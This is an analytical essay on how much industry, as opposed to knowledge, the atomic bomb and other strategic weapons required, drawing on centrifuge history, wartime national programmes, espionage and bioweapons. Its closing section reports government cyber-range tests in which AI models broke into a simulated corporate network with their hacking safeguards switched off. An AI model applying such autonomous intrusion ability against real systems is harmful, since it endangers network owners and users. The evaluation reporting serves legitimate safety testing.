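Even so, the solution was far from obvious. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm, but according to the National Security Archive, they were so weak that they would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. A decade after the Americans gave up on centrifuges, West German engineers had not found the solution either. Their failure makes it harder to blame Beams, but it also supports Kemp's main point, since Germany had precision industry.

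The United States had little reason to keep looking for a better way to enrich uranium, because it already had gaseous diffusion plants that worked, including K-25, on which it had spent half a billion dollars. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009), it decided after the war that centrifuges could not compete with these plants, and became interested again only after its spies learned of the Soviet centrifuge.

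### Would it have been ready by 1945?

If Beams had arrived at Zippe's design early in 1942, Westinghouse and other firms would have had about three years to mass-produce the centrifuges, assemble a plant and enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

The project could probably have made enough machines. Building 22,000 in two years would have meant about 30 a day. By comparison, K-25 and its extension needed 8,700 pumps and 130,000 instruments. A plant that produced the kilogram a day expected in 1941 could have been finished at the end of May 1945 and still have made the Hiroshima bomb's uranium-235 by late July. At the lower output feared in autumn 1942, 25,000 machines would have needed 17 months, so the plant would have had to be finished by the start of March 1944.

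Keeping thousands of linked machines running would have been harder. In a 1960 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, Union Carbide reported that it knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges together. General Electric estimated in a study at about the same time that the United States would need five years, including three for development, to build a plant that could compete on price. A wartime crash programme would have worked faster and ignored the price. K-25 was approved in December 1942 and began production in March 1945. A centrifuge plant might have matched that schedule, but there is little reason to think it would have started production much earlier.

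The financial saving is also doubtful. K-25 alone cost five to ten times what Compton's committee had estimated in 1941 for all enrichment. If the centrifuge had overrun its $44 million estimate by the same factor, it would have cost $220 million to $440 million, compared with K-25's $512 million. A centrifuge plant that worked well could also have made Y-12 unnecessary. But the managers built a second kind of plant whenever they were unsure of the first, so they would probably have built Y-12 anyway.

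Kemp is therefore right that the limits of manufacturing in 1942 did not stop the centrifuge. The stronger claim, that the project could have had one in time, seems more plausible in hindsight than it should. The captive engineers needed several years to find the design, and the wartime project had about three years to find it, manufacture it and use it.

### A plant the size of a school cafeteria

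Centrifuges made much smaller enrichment plants possible, but only from the 1960s onwards. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares such plants with K-25, which had 12,000 workers at its peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Milan reprints the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

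Kemp seems to be wrong on one detail, that by 1945 K-25 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. All of Oak Ridge used 0.9% of American electricity at its peak, so his comparison implies that Detroit used about 0.3%, although more than 1% of Americans lived there and the city was full of war factories.

The comparison must also account for output, because K-25 made much more uranium. Estimates from soon after the war put Oak Ridge's future production at six Hiroshima-type bombs a year. The table below therefore divides K-25's figures by six. It also counts Kemp's small staff as 50 people and converts K-25's plant cost, listed in the accounts as $456 million, into 2012 prices.

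| | K-25 | Small centrifuge plant | Ratio | Ratio per bomb a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12,000 | about 50 | 240 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Cost of building | about $7.2 billion | $20 million | 360 to 1 | 60 to 1 |

The corrected ratios are still rough. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium inefficiently, so if Kemp had in mind a bomb that needed less, K-25 could have supplied more than six a year and the gap narrows, perhaps by half. Dividing by six also understates the cost of a smaller diffusion plant, which would have needed just as many stages, so the centrifuge's advantage at small scale is larger than the table suggests. A centrifuge plant can be built small, but the wartime methods made sense only for a country that wanted many bombs or wanted its first one very quickly.

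The electricity requirement also fell. Union Carbide's 1960 study estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts, whereas K-25's planners had expected their plant to draw 193.

The $20 million is an estimate of what a plant might cost, not the actual cost of one that a country built. It also appears to leave out the uranium, the bomb and any failed attempts before the first plant works.

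### How small were the real programmes?

South Africa gives a better idea of what a small programme cost. It built six atomic bombs and part of a seventh before giving them up. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reconstructed the programme's history from interviews and official disclosures.

In the early 1980s South Africa's bomb-making organisation employed about 100 people, of whom only 40 worked directly on the weapons and 20 built them. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, about a twentieth of employment at Los Alamos in April 1945. Running costs rose from about 10 million rand a year to between 20 million and 25 million. The institute converts the later figure to between $5.9 million and $7.4 million, using the exchange rate of the mid-1990s. The rand was worth roughly a dollar in the early 1980s and had fallen a long way by the mid-1990s,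 so the conversion understates what the programme cost at the time.

These figures cover making the bombs but not the enrichment plant, which took much longer. South Africa used a process related to the centrifuge that spun the gas inside a stationary machine. Its scientists had enriched uranium in the laboratory by the end of 1967, and in early 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant. The plant began producing highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for one bomb in the second half of 1979. By then the first device had been without its uranium for about two years. The parts of the Hiroshima bomb had also sat at Los Alamos for three months for lack of uranium.

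Pakistan did use centrifuges. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied blueprints for them while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Pakistan bought equipment from several foreign suppliers and built a secret plant at Kahuta. Even with designs for the better method from the start, it needed well over a decade to get a weapon.

### Easier machines, slower projects

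Countries that started later took longer to get the bomb, although they should have been faster if the machines had become so much easier to build. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans reports that all seven countries that began a dedicated bomb project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2012, and they took about 17 years on average.

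| Project | Decision to seek the bomb | Years to success |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 |
| China | 1955 | 9 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 |

The 17-year average comes from only three countries and depends on the dates chosen. South Africa's five years exclude the enrichment research it had been doing since the 1960s. North Korea's 29 years end with its 2009 test because Hymans counts its 2006 attempt as a failure. The decline in the success rate is harder to dismiss.

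Hymans blames bad management. In his account, scientists and engineers work well when they have ample resources, control over their own work and an emotional commitment to the project. Leaders who rule through personal power, without strong institutions to restrain them, tend to interfere, which slows the project or makes it fail. China is his example of a country that avoided this, because General Nie Rongzhen, who ran its bomb programme, shielded the scientists from political interference under Mao Zedong. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing his book, agreed that good management matters but noted that Hymans was trying to prove a much more ambitious theory.

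Other specialists accepted part of the argument when they debated the book with Hymans in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). Matthew Fuhrmann objected that the Soviet Union had the kind of weak institutions Hymans describes and still ran the second fastest project in history. He also thought Hymans had dismissed political will too quickly, since the United States was fighting an enormous war when it built the bomb.

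Gaurav Kampani's objection bears more directly on industry. Saddam Hussein largely left Iraq's nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani partly blamed the authoritarian scientist in charge, but he also blamed a shortage of technical staff and a weak industrial base, which he thought Hymans had ignored. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but don't determine the outcome, so an exceptional manager such as Nie can overcome them.

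Centrifuge programmes varied just as widely in how long they took. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and began testing its first complete set of 164 linked machines in April 2006, according to Wood and colleagues. Union Carbide's team of 15 had run a linked set after 15 months. Management cannot account for the whole difference, because Iran worked in secret for most of that time and suspended enrichment for part of it, while Union Carbide had been running an enrichment plant since 1945.

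Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Kemp studied countries that built centrifuges and found that 14 of them had done so with minimal technical and human resources, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported. The former British diplomat Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, takes a slightly different count from the same article, saying that 13 of 20 countries managed without outside help. Several of the countries that built centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never went on to build a bomb. Hymans studied countries that tried to build one, and some of the failures he counted may be governments that changed their minds.

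Kemp also concedes much of Hymans's point. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but that a country still has to know how to run a research programme. He said Libya, and possibly Iraq, had been held back by their own institutions.

Management is mental work, so a shortage of it is in one sense a shortage of thinking. But where Hymans's explanation holds, the trouble was that leaders interfered with their scientists, and a better centrifuge design would not have stopped the interference.

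### What the centrifuge left for industry

Even a country with good managers needed some industry. In 1960 and 1964, Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of countries would take to build a small centrifuge plant that could supply a weapon. The National Security Archive published both estimates.

| Kind of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, working alone | 1964, knowing something of American work |
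|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry (Brazil, Israel) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry (Egypt) | 8 years, with help | could not do it | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

Knowledge of the American work saved two or three years, but it did not make up for missing industry. Countries in the second group would still have had to import some of their equipment, and those in the third could do nothing without foreign help. The 1964 study put Pakistan in the third group, and Pakistan eventually succeeded with stolen knowledge and imported equipment. Kemp thinks the estimates no longer hold, because the centrifuge's requirements have stayed the same since the 1960s while workshops in poorer countries have improved. If he is right, ordinary industrial growth explains part of the success usually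 credited to the better idea.

Precision manufacturing was the most obvious remaining requirement. South Africa had trouble mass-producing accurate components for its enrichment plant, and overcame this only because the government kept paying. It imported valves, instruments and machine tools despite international sanctions. When it could not buy one difficult part, its engineers spent time working out how to make it.

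Centrifuges also require chemical processing. They use the same corrosive uranium gas as K-25, so a country has to turn uranium into that gas and then turn the enriched gas back into metal. Unwanted chemical reactions helped keep South Africa's plant below its intended output throughout its life.

A better machine could not have removed the need for uranium either. Seven tonnes of natural uranium contain enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima-type bomb, but every real plant leaves some of it behind in its waste. A country that wanted such a bomb would therefore have had to mine or buy more than seven tonnes, whichever enrichment method it used.

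## What did other countries achieve with the knowledge but without the industry?

No other country built a bomb during the war. Britain and the Soviet Union did so later, but only after building the plants. Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted the bomb, which makes their programmes a natural experiment, though a rough one, because the countries also differed in wealth, war damage and how badly their leaders wanted the weapon.

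### Germany: a project that stayed in the laboratory

The German army had taken charge of fission research by September 1939, a month before the American Uranium Committee first met. Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, had written a theory of the reactor by December. But the project stayed very small. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, put its workforce at under 100 people, spread over 22 institutes, and its cost for the whole war at about 10 million Reichsmarks. They convert that to $2 million, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, it would be $4 million, or a five-hundredth.

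Wellerstein argues that Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never came close to turning what it knew into a production programme. He says the Germans also got several things wrong, but that the lack of a production programme mattered much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

This is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't explain why Germany never started on production. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares the bomb with the V-2 rocket, which cost Germany about 2 billion marks, and estimates that this was as heavy a burden for the German economy as $2 billion was for the American one. A plutonium-only Manhattan Project would have cost roughly $701 million, or about 1.75 billion marks at 2.5 marks to the dollar. So Germany spent about as much on the rocket as the cheaper route to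 a bomb might have cost. But some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2, a third of whom died, and they could not have replaced DuPont's engineers.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It could not have spared the money and labour for a complex like Oak Ridge, and Allied bombers could hardly have missed it. Electricity alone would not have prevented a bomb, since Oak Ridge's peak consumption was only about 3% of what Germany generated in 1943. Popp and colleagues think Germany could just possibly have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940, though they consider this very unlikely.

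### Was the graphite measurement a mistake?

The best-known scientific explanation for Germany's failure is that a faulty measurement turned it away from graphite reactors, the easier kind. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany instead relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe's experiment, and both Ord and *Piles of piles* repeat the story.

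*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reworked the wartime data and simulated Bothe's experiment. It found that his figure was about a fifth too high because he used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi used the same wrong value. Even with the correct value, the German graphite was impractical because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

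The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite to measure the impurities in its ash and found less than half the absorption he expected. Bothe did the same experiment two weeks later with a similar result. Neither knew that much of the boron escaped during burning.

Unusually clean coke, the carbon left over from refining oil, rescued the American reactor. Speer Carbon, a small Pennsylvania firm, had noticed that coke from a nearby refinery contained very little boron. The War Production Board then commandeered the capacity of a much larger manufacturer, National Carbon, which used the same coke and ran its furnaces hotter and for longer. Park and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the improvement to the coke and one third to purification in the furnaces. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers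 were short of every kind of coke.

So the graphite "mistake" was mostly a material shortage. Reed told the older story in *Piles of piles* but accepts the correction in his 2026 article with Popp and de Klerk. A better idea might still have helped, since chlorine gas can flush boron out of graphite, but chemists didn't have that process until 1947.

The same two articles show how far Germany was behind in materials:

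| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal | about 14 tonnes made in the whole war | 100 tonnes in the X-10 trial reactor |
| Heavy water | about 1.4 tonnes in the last reactor experiment | about 6.3 tonnes in the CP-3 research reactor |
| Impurities in the best graphite (equivalent boron, parts per million) | 6.6 | 1.4 |

### Errors that more thinking could have fixed

The layout of the German reactors was a scientific error. Heisenberg's group preferred to stack uranium in flat plates, although small lumps spaced through the moderator work better. Kurt Diebner, who led a rival group at an army research station, came up with the better arrangement in 1942 and soon got better results with uranium cubes. Heisenberg's group in Berlin kept using plates until 1944. Ord dates the first German attempt at using spaced lumps to February 1945, which overlooks Diebner's work.

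Germany's last reactor experiment, in a cave in the south of the country in spring 1945, finally used 664 of Diebner's uranium cubes. The reactor did not sustain a chain reaction, and the physicists estimated that it needed to be 50% larger, which implies about 1,000 cubes. *A note on German uranium stores* (Reed, 2019) puts the country's total at 1,064. Germany therefore had just about enough uranium for a working reactor, but not enough heavy water.

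A working reactor of that size would still have been useless for making bombs. The American CP-3, with more than four times as much heavy water, ran at 300 kilowatts. At that power it would have taken more than 70 years to make the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Here Wellerstein is right that the industrial step mattered more than the physics.

His explanation works less well for the decision whether to take that step. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days that a bomb needed fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, and that the amount required might be small. Their memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee. Nobody in Germany did equivalent work. As quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Peierls thought the German scientists overestimated the size of a weapon because they never calculated it carefully.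 Popp and colleagues call the lack of such a memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme, because without a memorandum the army had no sound basis for committing large resources.

That very small amount of thinking might have changed what the country's factories did. It might also have changed nothing, because an accurate memorandum would have had to report how difficult enrichment was.

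### The decision of 1942

Germany's leaders decided how far to pursue the uranium work as the war turned against them. In December 1941, with the army in trouble outside Moscow, the ordnance office had to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months. An official review in February 1942 concluded that the uranium work would not decide the war soon, and the army handed it back to a civilian research council. In June, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer funded a bunker for a large experimental reactor and put his resources into the V-2.

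The decision looks reasonable even with hindsight. A German project that moved as fast as the American one would have finished too late, because the United States needed another three years and two months from that June, and Germany surrendered in less than three years.

Popp and de Klerk go further and argue that the scientists deliberately held back to avoid interesting politicians in a bomb. They note that the project's reports contain no requests for more money, people or equipment, and that groups working on the same problem never met to compare results. But an academic project with no prospect of early success might have looked much the same. *Piles of piles* treats the scientists' later claims of moral restraint as a self-serving story they settled on after hearing about Hiroshima while interned in England. The scientists' motives remain uncertain, but the state never asked them for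 a bomb.

### Britain and Japan

Ord says Japan's programme grew quickly to about 100 researchers after 1941, and that a uranium shortage significantly constrained it. In 1939 Japan had two working cyclotrons, the machines physicists used to make the first traces of plutonium, while Germany had none of significant size. But even with plenty of uranium ore, 100 researchers could not have built a plant like Hanford.

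Britain is more informative, because its scientists had the understanding that the Germans lacked. In 1941 they led the world in the theory of the bomb, but they greatly underestimated the cost of producing it. According to Ord, the MAUD report estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, or £5 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American plants cost at least $870 million, about £220 million, and made fewer bombs. Britain might have found £5 million during the war, but it could hardly have found forty times as much, along with the builders and machinery, while German bombers were in range.

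Politics also mattered. In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or run it jointly. Churchill took almost two months to send a noncommittal reply, and by the time he signed an agreement in 1943, the Americans were far ahead. In a review of Graham Farmelo's book *Churchill's Bomb*, Wilson (2014) reports that Farmelo largely blames Churchill's reliance on a single scientific adviser. Wilson doubts that an equal partnership would have lasted in any case.

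British scientists then worked at Los Alamos and came home knowing a great deal about the American bomb. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with foreigners, and Britain had to go on alone. It got its bomb in 1952, seven years after Hiroshima. The Americans under Groves had taken less than half as long, although Britain started out knowing that the bomb worked and roughly how to make one. Britain was no longer fighting for survival, so some of the seven years may reflect a lack of urgency rather than a lack of industrial plant.

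### The Soviet Union: what stolen knowledge was worth

The Soviet Union is the strongest case, because its spies delivered much of what the Manhattan Project had learned. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, around the time American scientists learned of it. By 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, was reviewing a batch of about 3,000 pages of intelligence. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission, supplied a very detailed account of the implosion bomb.

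Some of this information corrected serious errors. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and had concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Allies were working on reactors with natural uranium. They reconsidered and almost immediately found the lattice arrangement for themselves. They also learned that reactors would make plutonium, and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. An American journal had published a strong clue to this in 1940, but Soviet scientists noticed the article only after they learned from spies' reports what to look for.

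The Soviets even got a warning about the poisoning that had stopped the first Hanford reactor. The first release of the Smyth Report mentioned the problem in one sentence, which the censors cut from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed the omission.

Stalin authorised a crash programme immediately after Hiroshima and told Kurchatov to ask for anything he wanted, according to The New York Review of Books' account of historian David Holloway's work. The Soviets carried out their first test four years later, in 1949. The Americans took less than three years from Groves's appointment to their first test, and they had no one else's results to copy.

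### What the Soviets still had to build

The Soviet project's first shortage was uranium. Ord puts the Soviet stock in 1943 at a couple of tonnes, while Medvedev (2015), in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, reports only 700 grams of powder left from before the war. Either amount was far too little, since a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. The United States and Britain had meanwhile gained control of about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet teams seized uranium in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov thought it brought the first reactor forward by about a year. Later supplies came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and new mines in Central Asia worked by prisoners.

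The Soviets then built production reactors, a chemical plant to extract plutonium, waste stores and a town at Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals. According to CIA documents quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, about 60,000 convicts worked on the project there, along with some 25,000 captured soldiers who had fought for Germany. The figure for soldiers is for 1956, and the one for convicts may be too, so the workforce before the first test could have been different.

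Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the whole Soviet project, though he gives no source. That would be about 0.35% of the Soviet population, and the Manhattan Project's roughly 485,000 wartime hires were the same share of the US population. The two numbers may not count the same things, since the American one leaves out workers such as the Congolese miners who dug the ore. Even so, there is no sign that stolen knowledge let the Soviet Union manage with a much smaller workforce.

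Even with the stolen knowledge, Kurchatov worked on both plutonium and uranium-235 instead of skipping enrichment and building only the cheaper plutonium route. He also did some work on heavy-water reactors. He knew by late 1945 that both kinds of bomb worked and that reactors were a practical source of plutonium. But he had reasons to pursue both materials, since spies' reports can be wrong and a government that wants a large arsenal can use both.

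### How many years did the spies save?

Ord reports the usual estimate, which is that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes says two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway thinks espionage saved months or even years, and Kurchatov said it gave "very important guidelines for our research".

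If the spies saved one to two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have needed five or six years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, instead of four. Spying would therefore have cut the time by between a fifth and a third. The German uranium that Soviet teams seized saved about a year on the first reactor, so a few shipments of ore may have saved as much time as all the spying did by the lower estimate.

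American forecasts offer a rough check on the estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that soon after the war, a group of experts weighed Soviet talent, technology and access to uranium and predicted a bomb in about 1951. A CIA history quotes an intelligence estimate from October 1946 that predicted one between 1950 and 1953. Adding one or two years to the actual date of 1949 gives 1950 or 1951, which fits both forecasts. Perhaps the forecasters judged Soviet industry about right and failed to account for spying, but they had so little evidence that the match could be luck.

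The estimate of one to two years also understates what all the American knowledge was worth, because it compares the real Soviet project with one that had no spies but still had the Smyth Report and the news of Hiroshima. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was possible one of the most important secrets. After August 1945 governments knew that enough spending would produce a bomb, whereas earlier they could have spent a fortune and got nothing.

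### Three young physicists and a bomb on paper

In the Nth Country Experiment, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The name refers to the worry about which country would be next to get the bomb. The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

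Livermore started with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three, although the physicists spent only about three person-years on it in all. They could use public literature and the laboratory's computers, and they communicated with their supervisors only in writing so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, which published the declassified records, the work concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

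Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is not convinced by the experiment. Censors have removed most of the evaluation, but in the surviving fragments two reviewers remark that confidence in the predicted explosion seemed unwarranted. The best evidence that the design would have worked is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague said the explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

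The report also estimated the cost of the industrial work, which the physicists did not have to do. It assumed a complex that could make five to ten weapons a year, and named plutonium production as the major expense. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. At a generous $50,000 for each of the three person-years, the design work would have cost a quarter of one per cent as much as building the plants. This comparison leaves out testing parts and making the bomb, which took up much of the effort at Los Alamos. Frank argued that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts. The rest is what specialists call tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot get from written instructions.

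### War damage, politics and priority

None of these cases isolates the effect of lacking industry. Germany had no production programme, but it also lacked a theory of the bomb and a government that wanted to build one. Britain had the theory but lacked urgency after 1945. Japan lacked uranium and much else. If a country never tried to build the plants, its case isn't evidence that it would have failed.

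The Soviet project after Hiroshima is the closest thing to a fair test of how long construction has to take, since it had both the knowledge and the highest priority. It took four years, probably longer than necessary, because the German invasion had wrecked much of the country and the project had to find its own uranium before it could fill a reactor. A country as rich as the United States, with the same stolen papers, might have finished in less than the three years the Americans needed, but no such country existed, so nobody knows how much less.

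Priority is also hard to separate from knowledge, because knowing that the bomb worked made governments willing to pay for it. Soviet intelligence obtained a summary of the British theory in September 1941, but the Soviet project still had only about 20 scientists in 1943. Stalin gave it whatever it needed only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima.

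## Which strategic weapons need less industry than the atomic bomb?

Cyber attack and codebreaking need the least industry of the weapons that governments treat as strategic. Biological weapons need much less industrial plant than the atomic bomb, though the large state programmes employed thousands of skilled people for years. A nuclear arsenal needs far more industry than the Manhattan Project did, because a country also has to build the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry the bombs. So far, the weapons that need little industry have done much less to decide wars or coerce states than those that need more.

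### The bomber cost more than the bomb

The Manhattan Project's accounts include almost none of the cost of getting the bombs to Japan. The B-29, which Boeing designed in 1940, carried them. Wellerstein multiplied the number of B-29s, 3,970, by a price of about $640,000 each and got $2.5 billion, excluding research and development. Estimates for the whole B-29 programme run from $3 billion to $3.7 billion. Even $3 billion is more than one and a half times what the bomb cost.

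The Air Corps was already looking for a "superbomber" two years before Pearl Harbor (Dowling, 2025, *The World War Two bomber that cost more than the atomic bomb*), and it did not order the B-29 to carry atomic bombs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *B-29 Superfortress*, the aircraft was a generation ahead of other heavy bombers and had the range to carry large loads across the Pacific. The B-29 first flew on 21 September 1942, the month Groves took over the atomic bomb project.

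The atomic missions needed very little of this fleet. Brookings counts 46 B-29s that the Air Forces modified for the project, just over 1% of the total. At Wellerstein's price, they cost about $29 million to build. The country already had the bomber for other reasons, so the bomb project got its delivery system nearly free, as it had the Treasury's silver. A country with no long-range bomber would have had to pay for the engines, factories and test flights as well as the few dozen aircraft it needed.

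The United States could have tried a cheaper way to deliver the bomb, by boat. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, and described a boat carrying one into a port. But an enemy can watch its ports, and a boat cannot reach an inland capital.

Delivery took most of the money in the Cold War too. Brookings' *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* puts American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices, or $5.8 trillion with the future costs of dismantling weapons and managing waste. The smaller total was about 29% of all American military spending in those years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning*. A breakdown in NTI's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* shows where the larger total went:

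| Activity | Cost ($ billion, 1996 prices) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building the bombs | 409 | 7% |
| Deploying them | 3,241 | 55.7% |
| Targeting and control | 831 | 14.3% |
| Defending against enemy bombs | 937 | 16.1% |
| Waste, dismantling and other costs | about 400 | about 7% |

Deploying the bombs cost eight times as much as building them. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in the same prices, less than 0.4% of the total.

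The ratio of delivery costs to warhead costs in current American programmes depends on what one counts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* estimates that new missiles, bombers and submarines will cost at least $516 billion to acquire, compared with $70 billion for their warheads. The ratio is about seven to one, but the $70 billion leaves out the buildings and equipment needed to produce warheads. The agency that makes the warheads will spend an estimated $720 billion on all its weapons work over 25 years, while buying and running the delivery systems will cost at least $946 billion. On that broader count, delivery costs about a third more.

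A nuclear power needs more industry than the Manhattan Project did. The project made a few bombs for use against a country that could no longer defend its airspace. To threaten a well-armed opponent for decades, a government needs weapons that can survive an attack and get past defences, and most Cold War spending on nuclear weapons went towards those abilities.

### Biological weapons: fewer plants, many people

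The American biological weapons programme employed about 4,000 people at its peak in the Second World War, roughly 3% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The Soviet programme was much larger. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in it who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said it employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s, nearly half the Manhattan Project's peak.

The Soviet programme also lasted far longer. If it employed an average of 30,000 people, in eight years it would have used more labour than the whole Manhattan Project did. Its budget is harder to compare, because the Soviet government set its own prices and hid much of the work inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

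These figures show what two rich states chose to spend, and a smaller programme might have been enough for some purposes. The best-known attempt by a small group to make and use biological weapons was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. The sect had assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited graduates in science and engineering. It tried for several years in the early 1990s but failed, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with biological weapons. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon.

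Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a weapons proliferation specialist, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the main limits on bioweapons programmes are tacit knowledge and organisation. A group can buy equipment and collect published papers fairly easily. Practical skill is harder to get because it builds up in teams that work together for years and fades when they break up. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping specialists from talking to each other. Even in the Soviet programme, sites that received written procedures from another site needed help from people who had done the work.

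Her explanation resembles Hymans's finding that leaders who interfered with their scientists slowed down their nuclear programmes. It fits Aum Shinrikyo well, since its leader tended to value loyalty over competence. But one badly run sect is weak evidence about what a well-run group could do, and laboratory work has become easier since the 1990s.

If she is right, biological weapons depend more on human ability and less on steel and electricity than the atomic bomb did. But much of that ability comes from practice in the laboratory, so adding theorists would not quickly supply it.

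Bajema and Zarka (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Revolution or Evolution?*, after spending a year asking specialists how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. They concluded that change would be gradual rather than revolutionary, and stressed that a programme that has acquired dangerous material must still solve the technical problems of delivering and controlling a weapon. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, which weakens its findings about expertise more than those about facilities and materials.

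No government has clearly coerced another by threatening it with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when the country had thousands of nuclear warheads and little need for a second, less predictable weapon of mass destruction.

### Breaking into a network for $168

A cyber attack needs no special material. The attacker needs a computer, a network connection and a way into the target system, and finding that way in takes mostly thinking.

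AI models can now do much of that labour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 a model completed one for the first time, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

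Designers planted a weakness in earlier ranges for the models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed Zero Energy's design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI and a security firm had spent five months designing, building and securing it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

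Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with hacking. Nobody was defending the network. And a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

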